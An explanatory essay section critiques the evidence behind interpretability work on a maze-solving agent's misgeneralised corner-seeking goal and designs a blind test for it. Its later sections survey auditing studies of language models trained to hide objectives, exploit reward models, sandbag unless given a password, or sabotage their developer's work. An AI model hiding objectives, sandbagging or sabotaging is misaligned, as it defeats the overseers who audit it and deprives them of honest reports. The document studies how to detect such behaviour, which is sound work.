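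Hindsight bias distorts judgments of how predictable a result was, but it could not have caused the mouse to walk to a false peak in channel 55. The team's written forecasts address this bias where they exist. Turner recorded no forecast for channel 55, but readers' doubts about such small edits address the bias there.

The bias is more likely to mislead people who say that anyone could have inferred the corner from the training region. Almost everyone who has made this inference already knew how the agent behaves or, like the readers who answered TurnTrout, had a link to the study that describes it. Evan Hubinger's 2019 proposal to tie the reward to a place is better evidence, because he made it before anyone had run the experiment. But Hubinger was designing a trap, and it is easier to foresee a false goal in one's own trap than to notice one in ordinary training data.

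### Confirmation bias

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them test other sets of three. Many assumed that the numbers had to rise by two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and confidently announced the wrong rule. The actual rule allowed any three increasing numbers, which they could have learned by trying a set that their own rule excluded, such as 1, 2, 3.

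Seed 0, with its dead end, was the maze team's equivalent of 1, 2, 3, and they dismissed it as an exception. This is the clearest instance of confirmation bias in the published work, and the one most closely tied to the corner, because the team used what they knew about the corner to decide which mazes to treat as normal.

The regressions are a more debatable case. The team expected the mouse to take the cheese more often when the decision square was near the training region, but they found the opposite. In the March post, Mini and colleagues noted that the expected sign appeared when this distance was the only predictor. But in the data for the paper, that distance alone correctly predicts 70.8% of outcomes, slightly worse than the 71.4% from always predicting cheese, so its sign in that regression is weak evidence about the agent.

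The team eventually set this distance aside as an artifact. They kept the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which shard theory had led them to expect to matter, even though it failed to predict the outcome in some of the regressions on a second batch of mazes. They seem to have held the unwelcome result to a higher standard. In their defence, they had a stated rule about sign flips, and the straight-line distance passed it. Readers cannot tell from the published work whether the team would have adopted the same rule if it had removed the effect they had predicted.

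### Unplanned choices in the analysis

In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a problem they called the "garden of forking paths". Researchers can run only one analysis and still get a misleading result if different data would have led them to run a different one. This can happen even when they act in good faith, because each choice can seem reasonable once they have seen the data. The uncertainty they calculate doesn't account for the other analyses they might have run.

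The maze work contains many such choices. The team selected the layer for the cheese vector after trying every available layer, picked the eleven channels by eye, and tuned the strength of the channel 55 edit on seed 0. They started the regressions with eleven distances, settled on four, and later cut these to three under a new rule. Grietzer consulted a statistician about which kind of regression to use, but no published plan fixed the predictors or the rule for dropping them.

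How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. The cheese vector's effect is far too large to come from a lucky choice of layer. The straight-line effect is far more vulnerable, because removing that distance costs the three-predictor model only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. In a single validation set of 1,050 mazes, the standard error of an accuracy of 82.4% is

√(0.824 × 0.176 / 1,050) ≈ 0.012,

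or 1.2 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, since the team averaged over several splits and tested both models on the same mazes. But a difference this small could easily depend on which predictors happened to be in the model. A fresh set of data is the standard remedy, and the team's second batch of mazes gave the effect only mixed support.

Outsiders cannot tell from the published work which edits and statistics the team tried and left out, or what they would have done if the first results had been different. There is good evidence that the team made some choices after seeing the data, but none that they searched through many versions of the cheese vector, the first edit they tried.

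*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises similar concerns about AI research. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. An analysis that did not correct for the thousands of locations it compared found apparent activity in the fish's brain. The 2025 paper cites Makelov and colleagues' illusion and work on whether mechanistic interpretability is "identifiable", meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation of a network.

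An untrained network can serve as a control, as the dead salmon did. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Julius Adebayo and others found that a popular group of methods for highlighting important pixels gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. The search for cheese-tracking channels could have the same weakness. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so whatever response the cheese produces tends to move when the cheese moves, even if the weights are random.

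Turner's team could have looked through the 128 channels of an untrained copy of the network in the same way. If they had picked out about eleven there too, the number would reflect the architecture and the investigators' judgment more than anything the agent had learned. Retargeting would still require a trained network, because an untrained one cannot navigate a maze to any target.

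## What a blind version of the experiment would need

In a blind test, analysts would have to name an agent's unintended goal without knowing where the cheese was during training. This would require new networks. The 15 existing ones were all trained with the cheese near the top right, so they are unsuitable even for an analyst who avoids their results, as Turner did.

### Training the networks

People outside the analysis could train eight networks of the original design. For each network, they would pick one of the four corners at random and place the cheese within the 5×5 block of squares nearest that corner. Training would take about 30 hours per network, or about ten days for all eight on one graphics processor.

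The trainers would also have to change where the mouse starts. It usually starts at the bottom left, so a network trained with cheese in that corner would hardly need to learn to solve mazes. A random starting square would make the four corners equally hard to reach on average. It would also distinguish between two descriptions that both fit the original agent, "go to the top-right corner" and "go to the far end of the maze".

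New networks may not learn the expected habit, since even the random seed can change an agent's preference. The trainers should therefore run each network in test mazes, record where the mouse ends up when it misses the cheese, and use that place as the correct answer. For example, a network trained with cheese in the top left might have learned only to go up, in which case "top left" would be the wrong answer about its goal even though it matches the training.

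Each draw should be independent of the others. If the trainers used every corner exactly twice, analysts who had recognised six of the networks could narrow down the other two by elimination.

### Three groups of analysts

One group would study only the agent's internals, another would study the internals and also run the agent in mazes, and a third would only watch its behaviour.

The internals-only group needs a restriction, because anyone who has all the weights can run the network and draw its vector field. The trainers could withhold the last layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities. But the group could then make little use of the 2023 edits, because the original team judged every edit by how it changed the mouse's moves. Testing those methods properly would mean comparing the group that has both kinds of access with the behaviour-only group.

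Without that comparison, even a perfect score would be no evidence for the methods, because videos of the original agent are enough to reveal the corner. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, use the term "elicitation confounder" for this problem, in which a tool for examining a model's internals seems to help when questioning the model would have worked as well. They trained 720 language models to follow hidden decision rules. An AI analyst then predicted each model's decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. When the models' explanations of their rules were true, the explanations alone worked at least as well as any tool. When explanations were absent or false, tools that measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit.

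Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what such a tool can add. Let D be the examples the analyst has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. The gain in the best achievable accuracy is at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. The maze network cannot explain itself, so V drops out, and D is the set of runs the analysts have watched. The more kinds of maze those runs cover, the less the internals can add to a prediction of where the mouse will go.

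Access to the internals can therefore help only if the trainers limit the behaviour both groups see. They could show runs only in 3×3 and 5×5 mazes, with the cheese always present. The training region covers the whole of such a maze, so the mouse should go to the cheese and show no preference for a corner. The analysts would then have to predict where it goes in large mazes. Safety researchers worry about a similar situation, in which a system behaves well in every test its makers can run. This setup would also be a hard test for the top-right vector, which is usually weaker in small mazes.

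### Scoring eight networks

An analyst who guesses among four corners is right about each network with probability 1/4. The probability of getting at least six of eight right is

P(6 or more) = Σₖ₌₆⁸ C(8, k) (1/4)ᵏ (3/4)⁸⁻ᵏ

= (28 × 9 + 8 × 3 + 1) / 4⁸

= 277 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0042,

or about 0.4%. Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. Analysts who say "top right" every time because they have read the 2023 work do no better, since the corners are random.

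An analyst who can identify each corner with probability 0.7 would reach a pass mark of six out of eight only 55% of the time. With sixteen networks and a pass mark of ten, the same analyst would pass 82% of the time and a guesser 0.16% of the time.

Comparing two groups takes even more networks. Suppose the group that can see the networks' internals is right about four networks that the behaviour-only group gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the groups were equally good, each of these four results would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the first group with probability 1/16, which is too high to rule out luck.

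Some of the networks should have no favourite corner, either because they were trained with cheese placed anywhere in the maze or because they were never trained. Without them, the experiment cannot measure how often analysts report a favourite corner that a network doesn't have. A blinded test on medical prediction models suggests that such false reports could be common. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed in eight clean ones. The auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, could only query the models for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models.

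### Goals outside the list

Choosing among four corners is much easier than identifying a goal without a list of options. An analyst could pass the test by noticing that one network favours "up" and "left", without considering that an agent might seek a place. Liu and Yang acknowledge a similar limit in their own study, where the instructions told the auditor which three kinds of flaw to look for.

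The list also leaves out real possibilities. The original agent's dead end in seed 0 is not in any corner, and a mouse that follows the right-hand wall would fit none of the four answers. If the trainers labeled a wall-following network "top right" because its mouse usually finishes there, a wrong description would be scored as correct.

The trainers could avoid a list by asking for predictions. For each of several unseen mazes, the analysts would give a probability q(s) that the mouse ends up on square s, and the trainers would average log q(s) over the squares where it ends up. An analyst who expects the mouse to end up in a dead end could earn credit for that without naming the goal. A high score would still not show that the network represents a goal, since an analyst could score just as well with a good description of the mouse's habits.

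### Contrast pairs without the answer

To build a steering vector, blind analysts would have to decide what to change in the picture. An analyst who knew about the reward but not the corner might try the following.

| Feature to vary | Probable effect of the edit | Use in finding the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese present or absent | The mouse ignores the cheese | Shows where the mouse goes instead |
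| Position of the mouse | Moves that suit the wrong square | Little |
| Colour of the walls | None, if the agent ignores colour | A control |
| Size of the maze | Hard to interpret, because most of the picture changes | Perhaps a stronger or weaker pull |
| Extra corridor at each of the four corners | Attraction to one corner, or to all four | Direct |

Varying the cheese would indirectly reveal that the mouse seeks the corner, because the vector field of a mouse that ignores the cheese shows where else it tends to go. But a group that studied only behaviour could learn nearly the same thing by leaving the cheese out, if it were allowed to design its own mazes.

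Comparing vectors from all four corridors would be a better use of the internals. If only the top-right corridor yields a vector that attracts the mouse, the analyst has found the corner without favouring it in advance. If all four do, the vectors do not reveal a favourite corner.

An analyst still has to think of corners, and the list of answers reveals that idea. Without a list, the analyst could change, one at a time, each square that the generator's rules allow to be either wall or path. A 25×25 maze has 312 such squares and 337 open squares, so making a vector from each change and drawing its vector field would take about 105,000 forward passes, which is feasible for a network this small. With 312 vectors, a few would seem to attract the mouse by chance, so the analyst would have to check whether the changes that produce effective vectors cluster in the same part of the picture across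 many mazes.

Even this search would fail if corner-seeking is only a fixed preference for "up" and "right". Such a preference would be the same for both pictures in any pair, so it would cancel when the analyst subtracts one set of activations from the other.

### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would favour, even where users would not want it, and to hide this objective. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.) Four teams then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained.

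Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways that exposed the objective, and using sparse autoencoders to examine its activations. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find the objective.

This looks like the comparison the maze experiment needs, but the losing team lacked access to both the internals and the training data, so its failure does not show that access to the internals was decisive. The training data may have mattered more. A maze test would have to withhold that data, because anyone could tell from a few dozen training mazes where the cheese is placed.

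Anthropic later released an open copy of this model, built on a different language model. Simple prompting methods failed to uncover its objective, but one internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the reward models' biases. The researchers already knew the objective and did not run an auditing game, so they could not tell whether finding this feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

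In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator different tools for finding them. Some tools produced output that looked informative to a judge who knew the answer but did not help the investigator find it. The investigator used these tools too little, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Channel 55 may be similar. Its bright patch is easy to recognise for someone looking for cheese, but a blind analyst has 127 other channels to consider.

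### A blind audit with harmless decoys

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative blind audit since then, because it tested for false alarms as well as misses. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to say which were which.

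The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and apply probes to their activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two models correctly, fewer than they would average by tossing a coin. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them.

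After the game, the two teams tried more methods together, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that success at this stage is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked blind. The same caution applies to the 2023 work on the maze agent.

Their models were difficult partly because a team had trained them to deceive auditors. Nobody trained the maze agent to hide anything, so it is closer to the models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three of those five models sabotaged their developer's work without having been trained to evade an audit. A human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours from records of their behaviour, with help from an automated agent that would have caught only one saboteur on its own. In a blind test with freely chosen mazes, the behaviour-only group would probably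 also discover the corner-seeking quickly.

### From language models to a maze network

A blind maze experiment can reuse the design of these audits, with a hidden answer, harmless decoys and a comparison group without access to the internals. The audits' success rates do not carry over to the maze network. Auditors can question a language model, start its answer for it, or have it continue a text in which it describes itself, none of which is possible with the maze network. But an analyst can compute the maze network's behaviour on every square of a maze, which they cannot do for every possible conversation with a language model.

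Tests on small networks are closer to this case. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of four networks that play Atari games, without letting it run them. The model named three of the four games, and 14 of its 20 answers were right. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. A blind reading of weights can therefore reveal something about what a network learned to do, at least for networks of 13,586 weights, but the maze network is about 260 times larger.

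Claude did worse when Kundu asked what data a network had learned from, because it tended to give the most familiar answer. It said "English" in all 15 runs on three text networks, although only one of them had learned from English. An AI analyst that has read about the maze agent might likewise say "top right". If the corner were chosen at random, that answer would be right a quarter of the time, so investigators who tested only one network could easily mistake this habit for insight.

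Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, compared access to a network's weights with access to only its predictions, using networks of up to 38,401 weights. They trained the networks on simulated patients and planted a known relationship in some of them. GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations, recovered the planted relationship every time with either kind of access. Those networks took about 20 numbers as input, so a modest number of queries could cover the important combinations. A maze picture can vary in far more ways, but the mouse's preference for a corner shows in so many mazes that a few dozen runs would probably be enough.
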